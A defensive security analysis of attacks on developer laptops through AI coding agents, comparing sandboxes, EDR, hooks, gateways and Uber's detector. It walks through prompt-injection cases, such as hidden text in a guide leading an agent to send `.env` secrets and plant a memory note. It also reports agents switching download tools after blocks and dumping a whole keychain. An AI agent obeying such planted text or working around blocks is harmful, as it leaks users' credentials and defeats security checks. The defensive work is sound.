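Suppose the developer downloads an unfamiliar open-source project and asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The project's setup script fetches a command from a DNS record and runs it. The attacker wants the cloud token on the laptop and a way to get back in later.

If approval prompts are the only protection, the developer trusts the folder, then approves the package installation and the first test run. The test fails with a message that the project needs its setup script. The agent asks to run the script, and the developer accepts because the request fits the task. The hidden command then runs with the developer's rights. It copies the token, opens a connection to the attacker and adds a hook to the developer's settings. The agent may still fix the bug, leaving the developer no reason to be suspicious.

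An operating-system sandbox lets the agent read and write in the project folder and connect to the package registry and the model provider, but blocks the rest of the developer's profile. The setup script may still get its command through a DNS lookup, because sandboxes often allow lookups so that programs can find permitted addresses. But the command can't read the cloud token or connect to the attacker's server. It could send small amounts of data in further DNS lookups, so the company should restrict those too. The command can also change the project, for example by adding a malicious test that runs when the developer later works outside the sandbox.

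A disposable virtual machine gives more protection than the sandbox. The developer copies the project into it, gives it no cloud or GitHub token and limits its network access as in the sandbox. The agent reaches its model through a broker. If the setup script takes over the whole virtual machine, it gets a public project and temporary access to the model. When the work is done, the developer copies out only the patch (a text file that lists the changed lines) and deletes the virtual machine.

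| Attacker's aim | Approval prompts | Sandbox | Disposable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cloud token | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, because the token isn't there |
| Connect to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Fails, apart from possible DNS leaks | Fails, apart from possible DNS leaks |
| Add a hook to the user's settings | Succeeds | Fails | Disappears with the machine |
| Put malicious code in the project | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds only if it is in the patch |

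The sandbox is better for daily work on the company's own code, because the agent can run without constant prompts and the developer keeps the usual tools. The virtual machine suits unfamiliar projects. If the company provides a ready-made image, the virtual machine might take ten minutes to prepare the first time and a minute or two after that.

The developer still has to read the patch before using it on the laptop. A fix for one failing test may change only 20 lines, which take a few minutes to read. If the patch also changes `.mcp.json`, a hook or the setup script, the developer should leave those changes out unless the fix clearly needs them.

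## What endpoint detection and response sees, misses and mistakes

Confinement can fail, so a company also has to notice an attack in progress. EDR can help because most attacks start programs, change files or open connections. The table lists the events that six attacks cause on a laptop and what would distinguish each attack from ordinary work.

| Attack | Process events | File events | Network events | Does EDR normally record them? | What would separate it from ordinary work |
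|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code run by a model file | Python starts a shell or another program; none if the code stays inside Python | Whatever the code writes | A connection to the attacker's server | Mostly yes | Loading a model seldom requires a shell or an unfamiliar address |
| Altered chat template | None until the agent acts on the model's answer | A download, or a write to a model file | An ordinary download, if any | The download or write, but not what changed | A comparison with the approved template |
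| Copied embeddings | The copying program starts | Reads of the index; perhaps a new archive | An upload | Yes, except for the reads | A program other than the search tool opens the index |
| Stolen token | The stealing program starts | A read of one small file | An upload; nothing on the laptop when the thief uses the token elsewhere | The start and the upload, but often not the read | An unfamiliar program opens the file; the service's log shows a new device or address |
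| Agent following hidden instructions | The agent starts shells and commands | Changes to the project or the user's profile | Connections by the agent or its commands | Yes, except for most reads | The user's request and the text the agent read |
| Planted startup item | A program starts at the next login | A new file in a startup folder | Often none at first | Yes | Which program wrote the file, and whether the user wanted it |

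The startup item is the easiest of these to detect, because few programs have a reason to write to that folder. The altered template is the hardest, because EDR may record that a program wrote to a model file, but not that ten lines of the template are new. A hash of the new file would help, but according to Broadcom's *Process Events*, Carbon Black EDR calculates one only for certain file types, such as programs and Office documents, and only for files under 10 MB on Windows. It wouldn't hash a 5 GB model file, so the company still has to check the hashes of its model files itself.

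If a thief uses a stolen token from another computer, that use leaves no trace on the laptop. Only the service's log can show it.

### Theft that only reads files

An infostealer can copy a session log or an embedding index without changing either. EDR products often don't record these file reads, because programs open files constantly and storing every event would take a lot of space. The events they do record vary by product and operating system.

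On Windows, Sysmon has events for creating and deleting files, but Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists none for reading them. Sysmon's network connection event is off by default. The Windows security log can record a read, but only for files on which someone has turned on auditing, according to Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*. Carbon Black's four file events cover creation, writing and deletion. Trend Micro records process starts, file changes and connections by default, but records file openings only in what it calls hypersensitive mode.

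Elastic, another EDR vendor, records file openings on Windows, but only for files whose paths match a list of sensitive patterns. The list it published for version 7.15 covers browser passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials, but not the folders where Claude Code and AnythingLLM keep their data. The current list may be longer. Elastic also creates only one event per process for each pattern, so an investigator may see that a program opened an SSH key but not how many others it opened.

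Microsoft Defender customers can fill some of the gap with custom collection rules, a preview feature that can add file access to the default data. The rules work only on Windows and need a connected workspace in Sentinel, Microsoft's paid log service. Each rule can collect up to 75,000 events per device in 24 hours and then stops until the period resets. That averages about 52 events a minute, so a rule for a whole project folder could easily reach the limit during a build. A rule that covers the token file and the embedding index, but excludes access by the agent and the search tool, should stay well below the limit.

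macOS can provide records of file access, but most vendors don't collect them all. Phorion's *#1 in the EDR Telemetry Project* describes a comparison of macOS products from March 2026, in which Phorion got 82% of the available points, Elastic 39% and Microsoft Defender 32%. Phorion sells the winning product, and the score measures how many kinds of event a product records rather than how many attacks it detects. Still, Phorion's explanation that most vendors avoid file-access events because there are so many fits the other vendors' documentation.

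A small test gave a similar result. In *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, the pseudonymous researcher nxb1t (2026) reports running a Python script that zipped Claude Code's folder on a Mac. The monitoring tool showed Python starting and the new zip file, but not the access to the folder. nxb1t guessed that this was a limitation of macOS, but Phorion's product does record such access, so the cause was more likely the tool or its settings.

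Elastic's detection rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025, updated September 2026) notes that file-access events are "not yet implemented" on Linux, but the Linux audit system, auditd, can record them. nxb1t wrote an auditd rule for the folder of the coding agent OpenCode, and the rule detected a script reading the files there. A company has to choose which folders to monitor itself, because Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* by default leaves out ordinary users' home folders, where agents keep their tokens and logs.

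Recording a read is only useful if a rule can distinguish theft from normal use. Splunk's *Windows Cloud Sensitive File Read Access By Uncommon Process* flags any program outside a list of known tools that reads Azure's token files. The same approach suits an agent's token file and an embedding index, since few programs need to open either. Elastic's *Sensitive File Access followed by Compression* also checks what happens after the read, flagging a Mac program that opens a sensitive file and then compresses data within 30 seconds. This could catch a thief who compresses an embedding index before uploading it, but it could also flag backup software, which does much the same.

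These rules don't help much against a hijacked agent, because the agent is itself one of the known tools. Elastic's rule for agents that open sensitive files checks the name of the program that opens the file, so it misses the access if Claude Code runs `cat` to display a file of cloud credentials. Another Elastic rule covers credential access by processes descended from an agent, so a company that uses Elastic's products should turn on both.

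### One week of blocked agent activity

The security company Sophos examined a week of data from June 2026 to find out which of its Windows rules coding agents triggered. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* groups the results by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Credential access made up 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules, and execution made up 28.8%. Sophos counted machines rather than events, so an agent that retried a command 50 times didn't inflate the total.

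Sophos doesn't give the number of machines, but it may be very small. Counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 would produce the published percentages. The 3 would be for a group of little-known programs that Sophos blocked. The shares of the four credential rules similarly fit counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger totals could give the same percentages. If the total was 73, the 95% confidence interval for credential access would be about 45% to 67%. These are shares of blocked activity, so they don't show how often agents do something that Sophos blocks.

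The most common credential rule triggers when a program uses Windows' Data Protection API to decrypt data saved by a browser. In one example, Claude Code was controlling a browser with GStack, a popular package of skills, and the skill started PowerShell, which decrypted the browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right, because an infostealer would do the same.

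In another session that looked worse, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager. It was running with permission bypass, so nobody had to approve these steps. Sophos doesn't report what the user had asked for.

In a third case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org. It first used `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried again a second later. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched within three seconds to `bitsadmin`, another built-in tool. Sophos blocked that too.

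When a program switches to another tool after one fails, security analysts usually take it as a sign of a human intruder, because simple malware doesn't try alternatives. Agents do, so a rule that blocks only one download tool may lead them to one that no rule covers. Giving agents an approved way to install software would probably work better than adding a rule for each tool they try.

Sophos's EDR also recorded and blocked an attempt by Cursor to put a script in the Windows Startup folder. The script's name suggested that it launched an application called EZConvert, but the analysts didn't have the script's contents, so they couldn't confirm its purpose or tell whether this was an attack.

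Sophos's silent rules, which record activity without blocking it, had a different mix of hits. Evasion accounted for 38.5% and command and control, meaning communication between malware and its operator, for 34.0%. According to Sophos, agents match these rules because they make network calls, start other programs and write commands in some of the same ways attackers do. A company that turned all its silent rules into alerts would get many alerts about ordinary development.

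### About 15 attacks in 73,000 alerts

A larger data set comes from Intezer, which sells automated alert investigation. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. The counts below come from applying Fishbein's percentages to that total.

| Type of alert | Share | Approximate number |
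|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Unsafe use: real exposure but no known attack | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attacks | 0.02% | 15 |

Because 0.02% is rounded, the number of attacks could be from about 11 to 18. The confirmed attacks were all phishing emails, not attacks through an organisation's own agent. The emails used well-known AI names, and one example was a fake invoice for a contract with Anthropic.

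Fishbein's review is good evidence that most alerts about agents are false alarms, but it can't show how many attacks EDR missed. If malware copied an embedding index without triggering a rule, Fishbein had no alert to review. If investigators mistook an attack for a developer's work, it would also count as a false alarm.

Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and passed 5.4%, about 3,900, to a human analyst. It had rated only 79.8% as benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, about 1,400, despite rating them suspicious or malicious. There may have been good reasons, but a company that closes alerts automatically should have someone regularly check a sample of those cases.

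Severity labels didn't help much. More than half of the alerts rated "critical" came from one rule at one customer, where a coding agent had used the Windows program `Expand.exe` to set up a shell. The genuine Claude Desktop installer triggered an alert called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several companies. Among the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign.

The exception was a rule for detecting ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run a malicious command themselves. Only 37% of the rule's AI-related alerts were benign. It often fired when someone started an agent with permission bypass, which Fishbein classes as unsafe even if the agent is doing legitimate work.

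Permission bypass was the main problem among the roughly 4,200 cases of unsafe use, though Fishbein gives no separate count. It was also the largest source of false positives. In every sample Fishbein examined, a developer was using the agent for real work. EDR can easily detect a bypass set in the command that starts the agent. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026) does this for five agents. Such a rule will miss a bypass set in a configuration file.

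Some of the other unsafe cases needed quick action. While looking for a single token, one agent wrote every secret in the macOS keychain to a temporary file. In another case, an AI code editor opened a tunnel that made the laptop reachable from the internet. Neither case involved an attacker, but another program could have read the file, and a stranger could have found the tunnel.

Fishbein gives two very different figures for the growth in AI-related alerts. The first is a 685% rise between February and June 2026, which is nearly an eightfold increase, or about 67% a month. The second, in the conclusion, is 18-fold growth in six months. The periods may differ, though Fishbein doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because it covers the months when reporting was stable. Some of that growth may come from new Intezer customers rather than heavier use of agents.

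### Events that matter only in combination

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac on which no single event settled whether there had been an attack. The main sequence took place on 23 July:

1. Claude Code ran with an option that allowed permission bypass.
2. A shell under Claude Code kept requesting a login page at a temporary internet address until the page responded. It then logged in with a username and password and retrieved figures on spending.
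3. A tunnel program connected to Cloudflare, apparently to make an application on the laptop available from the internet.
4. The session installed LaunchAgents, which are macOS files that start programs automatically. They kept the tunnel running, and one checked it every 60 seconds.

Together, these events meant that a private application was open to the internet, someone had a working login, and the access would survive a restart. Each event could have been routine on its own, since web developers often test login pages, many use tunnels to show unfinished work to colleagues, and a startup item can be a sensible way to keep a service running.

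Elastic says the developer may have been using Claude Code to run a dashboard remotely, or someone may have been setting up unauthorised access, but it doesn't decide between the two. The repeated requests resembled malware contacting its operator, but they could also have been checks of whether the application was ready. Elastic's records didn't include the full command for the tunnel, so it had to infer part of what the program did.

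The developer's request to Claude Code would probably have answered the question. A security team that doesn't have that request can ask the developer, but shouldn't wait for the answer before closing the tunnel and changing the password. The password was in the command line, so it was in the EDR records too.

Earlier alerts gave some context but did not settle the matter. Elastic's software had flagged tunnel and VPN programs on 20 July. The next day, the `cat` command wrote to Claude Code's `MEMORY.md` file. An attacker could plant an instruction this way, but the agent could also use `cat` to save a note. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* looks for similar changes to an agent's settings. An unexpected program is a stronger warning there because settings change less often.

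No single Elastic rule covered the whole sequence. One fired on the startup items and others on the internet addresses. A low-priority rule recorded programs started by the agent, including harmless ones such as `git status`. It also recorded Claude Code using Apple's `security` tool to read its own token from the keychain, which is documented behaviour. Malware could run the same command, so it is important to know which process started it.

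Elastic (2026) has a rule that partly automates this kind of analysis. It raises a critical alert when detections of two or more types occur under the same agent process. The rule excludes nine named detections, presumably because they are too noisy. A rule like this would suit the Codex session at Sophos, where the two download tools set off two different detections seconds apart.

The rule would be less useful for the July case because it runs every five minutes and looks back only nine minutes, so it can't connect alerts from different days. It also ignores nine detections, including "Persistence via GenAI Tool", which fired on the startup items. The company still needs that alert separately, and an analyst to review alerts from the whole week.

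### The dispute over EDR's blindness

Some vendors say that EDR can't see agents at all. In *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026), Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, said of agents that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs". A week earlier, SentinelOne had announced a product that connects an agent's prompt with the actions that follow. Corde also said that only EDR vendors, or companies with similar software on the laptop, could really do this.

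Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) describes a "structural blind spot" in EDR and recommends Agentic Endpoint Security, which the company sells. It reports no test in which an ordinary EDR product failed to record an agent's actions.

Findings from Sophos and Elastic contradict the broad version of this claim. Their ordinary sensors recorded which agent started a command, usually the command itself, and many of the resulting files and connections. Sophos also blocked several of the actions. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since they sell EDR, but they published specific process trees and commands, which are much better evidence than a general statement that EDR is blind.

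Endpoint detection and response (EDR) doesn't normally record the user's request, the web page the agent read or the model's stated reason for a command. For example, it can show that Codex downloaded Python, but not whether the user wanted Python or a hidden instruction led Codex to download it. Better behavioural rules can't fully solve this, because the recorded behaviour can be the same in both cases.

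EDR also misses actions that happen outside the system it monitors. If an agent asks a remote MCP server to delete a ticket, the laptop's records may show only an encrypted connection. If the agent's commands run inside a virtual machine, a sensor outside it may not record individual processes. Corde was right to mention virtual machines but wrong to suggest that Claude's language model, which runs remotely, is embedded in the laptop software.

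A company therefore shouldn't replace its EDR just because it uses agents. It should first check which events its current product records and which decisions its analysts can't make from those records. If the analysts mostly need to see the prompt, agent-level telemetry will help. If they need to know who read a token file, adding file-access records may be cheaper and more useful.

### Tuning the rules without exempting the agent

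Most alerts about agents are false alarms, and analysts will stop reading them carefully unless the security team reduces their number. The team should start with the rules that take up the most time. To find them, it can collect two to four weeks of alerts, mark those with an agent among the parent processes, and count them by rule.

The team should then read a random sample of alerts from each noisy rule and ask the developers what they were doing. If all 60 alerts in a sample are harmless, the true share of harmful ones could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence, so the result can justify narrowing the rule but not switching it off.

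How far to narrow a rule depends on how much damage a hijacked agent could do with the same action. An oddly formatted PowerShell command isn't dangerous by itself, so the team can narrow that rule for cases where a known agent runs the command in a project folder. Decrypting browser passwords is dangerous no matter who asked for it. Sophos makes a similar distinction, and The Hacker News suggests narrowing rules by parent process, working folder or download address reputation while keeping the rules on credentials.

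| Activity under an agent | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Routine shells, tests and `git` commands | Record without an alert |
| Unusual PowerShell formatting | Narrow by agent and project folder |
| Download with a built-in tool | Narrow by agent and approved address |
| Installation of a signed agent | Narrow by publisher, program and the specific installer action |
| Start with permission bypass | Keep the alert, except on approved isolated machines |
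| Decryption of browser credentials or a full keychain dump | Keep alerting and block |
| Unfamiliar startup item | Keep alerting; block unless the company has approved it |
| Tunnel from the laptop to the internet | Keep alerting; block unless the company has approved it |

For example, a narrowed download rule might allow `certutil` only if a correctly signed copy of Codex started it and the file came from python.org and went to the developer's project folder. The rule would still fire if the same agent downloaded a program from an unknown address. Checking only for the name `codex.exe` would be too weak because malware can use that name.

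The team shouldn't exempt everything an agent does from alerts. Suppose the company exempts all of Claude Code's child processes, and the developer asks Claude Code to fix the unfamiliar project from the previous section. The hidden command in the setup script descends from a genuine, signed copy of Claude Code, so the exemption suppresses alerts for everything the command does, including stealing the cloud token, though EDR may still record it.

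Malware can also exploit the exemption by starting the agent itself, as the Nx malware did. In that case the process tree shows that an installation script, not the developer's terminal or editor, started the agent. The team should keep an alert for this, with exceptions for the company's own automated jobs.

Silencing an alert is usually safer than stopping collection of the events behind it, because analysts can still search those events if they later discover an attack. Microsoft warns that EDR exclusions may override custom collection rules, so a company that excludes an agent's folder could also lose the file-access logging it added to protect that folder.

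Narrower rules can still save a lot of time. At the rates in Intezer's data, 1,000 AI-related alerts would include about 941 false alarms and 58 cases of unsafe use. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 would take about 167 hours. If narrower rules removed 90% of the false alarms and nothing else, about 152 alerts would remain, which would take about 25 hours to review. The 90% is an assumption, but at that rate a team would save most of the review time without a complete exemption. A complete exemption would save the other 25 hours, but it would also hide the cases of unsafe use.

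After each change, the team should test that the important alerts still work. On a laptop with no real secrets, the team can have the agent read a fake token, list the items in a test keychain and create a harmless startup item, and have an ordinary script copy a small embedding index. The team should then check whether EDR recorded each action and whether it raised an alert. If EDR recorded the action but raised no alert, the team can write a rule. If EDR recorded nothing, the team has to change what the product collects or use another data source.

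A fake token can also reveal credential theft when EDR didn't record the file being read. The team creates a credential with no useful permissions, puts it in a file that legitimate programs don't use, and sets the service to raise an alert whenever someone tries it. A thief may then trigger the alert by testing the stolen credentials from another computer.

Exceptions need an owner and an end date, because agents change quickly and a rule that fits one version may be too broad for the next. Reviewing exceptions every three months and after major agent updates is a reasonable start. If an exception hasn't matched anything since the last review, the team can remove it.

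## Recording and blocking actions inside the agent

EDR can show that Claude Code started a script, but not what the developer had asked for or what the agent had just read. A company can get this information by reading the agent's session logs, using hooks that inspect each action before it runs, or putting a gateway between the agent and its model or tools.

### Session logs and exported events

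Session logs are the easiest place to start because many agents already write them. The sensor that Li and colleagues built at Uber reads the local logs of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and links each prompt to the reasoning, tool calls and results that followed. It also collects the laptop's MCP settings and a list of installed packages. The sensor has to be built for each product's log format, and it can't cover a home-made script that keeps no log. It also can't block actions, because they have already happened by the time it reads the log.

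Some agents can send events directly to a company server. In a guide published by Elastic, Niemi lists the events that Claude Code can export, including prompts, tool results and whether the user or a setting approved each action. The export is off by default. Even when it is on, it omits the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless the company changes two more settings. Omitting them protects privacy but also removes most of the evidence an investigator would want.

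### Hooks

Hooks, which attackers can misuse to run commands on a laptop, also let defenders check what the agent is about to do. Before a tool runs, Claude Code sends the hook a description of the call and waits for a response. In an example from Anthropic, a hook script denies a call because it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code then blocks the command and gives the model the reason. If the script returns no decision, the normal permission check follows.

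*Claude Code Hooks Explained* explains that exit code 2 blocks an action, but exit code 1, the usual signal that a program has failed, doesn't. A hook that crashes will therefore usually let the action go ahead. According to claude.nagdy.me, an unofficial guide, Claude Code versions from 2.1.295 have a setting that makes a failed hook block the action instead. This setting is safer for hooks that protect secrets, but a broken hook will then stop the developer's work.

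A hook can also miss a change because it checks only part of the tool call. One of Anthropic's example hooks protects files such as `.env`, where projects often keep passwords, by checking the file path in the tool call. A shell command that changes the same file has no separate path field, so the hook would let it through. Checking the whole command has the same limit as an approval prompt, because the command may contain only `npm install` or the name of a setup script, not the commands these run. The agent therefore still needs a sandbox.

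### Gateways

A model gateway passes requests from the agent to the model provider. Because the harness sends the conversation with each request, the gateway receives the prompts, file contents and tool results. It can block a tool call by withholding the part of the model's answer that requests it. A tool gateway sits between the agent and its MCP servers, so it receives only the calls to those servers and their results. The agent's built-in shell and file tools bypass it.

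Li and colleagues decided against relying on gateways because, they argue, gateways require changes to the agents, don't work with streamed answers and miss context such as the original prompt and the installed packages. The missing prompt is a problem mainly for tool gateways, since a model gateway receives the prompt.

Coverage depends on how the company routes its traffic. One of Microsoft's protections for tool calls doesn't cover agents that use unsupported tools or don't connect through Microsoft's MCP service, according to the Substack newsletter rodtrent. A model gateway can cover even a home-made script if the company blocks every other route to a provider. It won't cover requests to a model on the laptop unless the agent sends those through the gateway too.

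| | Session logs | Hooks | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents whose logs the sensor can read | Agents that support hooks | Any agent whose traffic passes through it |
| Delay | Up to an hour at Uber | Checks before the action | Checks in transit |
| Blocking | No | Yes | Yes, for the traffic it handles |
| Employee privacy | Usually copies whole sessions to a server | Can check on the laptop and report only detections | Handles whole conversations, even if it stores little |

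Employees may ask an agent about their health or a dispute with a manager, and collecting whole sessions would copy those conversations too. A less intrusive option is to export only the names and times of tool calls, and fetch the full log from the laptop after an alert. By then, however, the agent may have deleted the log or malware may have changed it.

### How Uber's detector works

The sensor in Uber's Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) system runs hourly and takes an average of 0.182 seconds per run, or about four seconds a day. Over ten months, ADR reached more than 7,200 computers, and it now processes over 10,000 agent sessions daily.

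A language model, GPT-4o, first checks each session for warning signs such as suspicious instructions or access to credentials. It closes only clearly harmless cases and sends the rest to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a deeper check. The second model can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and check company policies. In the benchmark described below, the first check settled 40.7% of tasks, in 2.3 seconds each. Tasks that needed both checks took 29.7 seconds. The average cost was $0.024 per task, so 10,000 similar sessions a day would cost about $240.

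Another part of ADR, the Explorer, looks for attacks that the detector might miss. It changes and combines known attacks, tries them in a sandbox and scores each one:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε is how far the attack got, σ is how harmless it looked and τ is how much damage it could do. Because the formula multiplies these values, an attack that fails immediately scores close to zero however harmless it looks. Doubling the potential damage multiplies the score by 2.3. New variants for the next round come from the best attacks. An AI agent in the Explorer also adds useful discoveries to the guidance that the second model uses.

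### What the benchmark shows

The team built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 42 malicious and 260 benign tasks, and used it to compare ADR with three other systems. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines fixed rules with a model that classifies prompts. GuardAgent uses a language model to check actions against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares actions with 301 known attack patterns and sends uncertain cases to a language model. The team also tested all four systems on 93 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

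| System | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks on its own benchmark, or 67%. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 79%. It caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five in which an agent misused its permissions. Five attacks are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result makes sense because an agent misusing its permissions can look much like one doing its job.

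The first check caused some of the misses. When the researchers sent every task directly to the second model, ADR caught 80.5% of the attacks, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29% more. A company that can review more alerts might prefer that setting.

ADR had an advantage over the other systems in this test because its guidance covers the same 17 attack techniques the team used to design the benchmark. Without the guidance, ADR still caught 58.5% of the attacks, compared with 40.5% for ALRPHFS, so the advantage doesn't explain the whole difference.

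Zero false alarms in 260 tasks doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each benign task has a chance p of causing a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in 260 is (1 − p)^260. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 1.15%

At 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean about 115 false alarms daily. At LlamaFirewall's measured rate there would be about 1,500.

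This calculation assumes that real sessions resemble the benchmark's benign tasks, many of which GPT-4 generated. That assumption matters because ADR's false-alarm rate differs between benchmarks. On AgentDojo's 55 benign tasks, ADR raised three false alarms, a rate of 5.5%, which would mean about 545 a day at the same volume. A company should therefore measure the rate on its own sessions. If 3,000 ordinary sessions produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, or ten a day at Uber's volume.

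### What happened in production

At Uber, 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false positives. Another 17% came from harmless activity such as the company's own security tests, and 34% were real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Li and colleagues say many of the false positives were long but harmless sessions, for example on large codebases, that the system escalated as a precaution. They don't give the number of alerts, so another company can't use the 49% to estimate how many false alarms to expect per session.

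The system found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that had left Uber's network through agents. Analysts often saw the alerts too late to prevent the exposure, so the team added a hook that checks each prompt before Cursor or Claude Code sends it. The hook searches for text in the format of known keys and for unusually random strings, and it can block the prompt.

Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook flagged 212 distinct credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. This figure measures only the simple hook, not the two language models, and it doesn't account for secrets the hook missed. The hook could miss an ordinary password, such as a name and a year. It also checks only prompts, so it wouldn't stop the agent from later reading a password in a file and sending it to the model provider.

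ADR also detected two staged attacks. In one, Uber's testers added a shell tool to an assistant and got it to download and run code. The other copied a published attack in which an email creates a support ticket with hidden instructions. When Cursor reads the ticket, it finds credentials and sends them out. ADR flagged the instructions, the access to the credentials and the upload. Li and colleagues don't report catching a real attack of this kind at Uber, where they say most types of attack are extremely rare.

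### Weak points of log-based detection

With an hourly scan, an action waits 30 minutes on average before the sensor reads it, which is enough time for a thief to use a stolen token. Li and colleagues acknowledge the delay and address it with the credential hook, but the hook covers only one kind of harm. Running the full detector before every action would add about 14 minutes to the average benchmark task, which had 28.5 tool calls, if each check took 29.7 seconds.

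Malware running as the user can change or delete a session log before the sensor reads it. Li and colleagues discuss attackers who try to influence the detector's models, but not log tampering. Sending events to a server as they happen leaves malware less time to alter them. Comparing the log with EDR records also helps detect tampering. If EDR shows that Claude Code started PowerShell and the log has no matching tool call, someone may have edited the log.

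The model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. ADR uses the reasoning to see how the agent interpreted a request, but the paper doesn't examine whether the reasoning is accurate. An altered or backdoored model can also hide its actions, as in the earlier tests where a coding agent inserted a malicious link without mentioning it. An investigator should start with what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned.

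A central log store is also an attractive target because it collects secrets from every laptop. Li and colleagues report that Uber removes secrets automatically where possible, encrypts the data in transit and lets only security staff see it. Uber's legal and privacy teams also reviewed the system. But Uber keeps the data for 13 months, while Claude Code deletes its local logs after 30 days by default. Automatic removal can miss ordinary passwords and customer records, so I think 13 months is too long to keep full session text unless the company has a specific need for it.

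### Microsoft Defender's runtime protection

Microsoft Defender can block an agent's action before it runs. It checks the user's prompt, each tool call and each tool's response. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions to send the project's `.env` file to an outside address. Defender is meant to detect the instructions in the tool's response and block the action before the file leaves the laptop.

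Microsoft says this protection became generally available on Windows in November 2026. The first preview, in June, supported only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. A later list from jeffreyappel.nl, published during the preview, adds the GitHub Copilot app, Claude Desktop's Code mode and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for VS Code. All of these tools use hooks.

For some agents without suitable hooks, Defender instead inspects network traffic between the agent and its model. The list of these agents includes OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop and ChatGPT Desktop in chat mode. This method doesn't work with agents that accept only a specific certificate or that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. Neither list includes Cursor or Codex, although Shteinberg said in June that support for Codex was coming soon.

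Defender mainly looks for prompt injection, so it may not stop an agent that does something dangerous on its own initiative. For example, the case in which an agent copied a whole keychain while looking for one token might not count as an attack. A company can write its own hook to block such actions, whatever their cause.

Apparently no one has published an independent test of how many attacks Defender catches. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* examines the feature on one computer but doesn't trigger a detection. It shows that the hooks for Copilot start a Defender program with a 12-second time limit. If the program is missing, the hook command does nothing, so a company should check that the program is there. It should also find out what happens when a scan takes longer than 12 seconds.

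A reader of jeffreyappel.nl commented that Microsoft's own test prompt raised no alert, but it's unclear from one comment whether the product or its settings were at fault. Blocking that prompt wouldn't prove much either, because Defender could simply recognise the published text. A better test would put new, harmless instructions in web pages, project files and tool responses. It should also include ordinary security articles that quote such instructions, to measure false alarms.

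Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which records detections without blocking them, and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks. These alerts have the lowest severity, "Informational", so analysts have to look for them. Audit mode also won't stop a real attack, so test laptops shouldn't hold important credentials.

### One incident with and without the agent's records

Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to upgrade a payment library. Later, an EDR rule flags a connection to an unfamiliar address. An analyst finds these events:

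1. At 10:02, the developer's terminal starts Claude Code.
2. At 10:05, Claude Code connects to a documentation site.
3. At 10:06, it creates a file called `check-config.js` and starts Node.js, which runs the file and connects to the unfamiliar address.
4. At 10:07, Claude Code deletes the file and runs `npm install`.
5. At 10:09, it writes to `MEMORY.md`.

The new package didn't cause the connection, because the agent installed it afterward. The script could still be a harmless test that the developer requested, or the agent could have followed hidden instructions. EDR recorded the script's name, but not its contents or which files it read. The analyst can disconnect the laptop as a precaution, but doesn't know which credentials to replace.

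The analyst then gets the session log and the events that Claude Code exported, with full details turned on.

| Time | Agent's record | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The developer asked for an upgrade and for any resulting errors to be fixed | The developer didn't request an upload |
| 10:05 | The upgrade guide contained hidden text telling AI tools to run a "configuration check" | Where the instruction came from |
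| 10:06 | The model reasoned that the guide required the check | A likely explanation, but not proof |
| 10:06 | The script read `.env` and sent its contents to the unfamiliar address | Which secrets left the laptop |
| 10:06 | A setting approved the command automatically | The developer never saw a request for approval |
| 10:09 | The agent saved a note to run the check before every upgrade | The attack could happen again |

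The team can now replace the database password and payment key that were in `.env`, delete the note from `MEMORY.md` and search other employees' sessions for the same guide. The times of the tool calls match those of the process, file and network events in EDR, which makes it less likely that someone altered the log.

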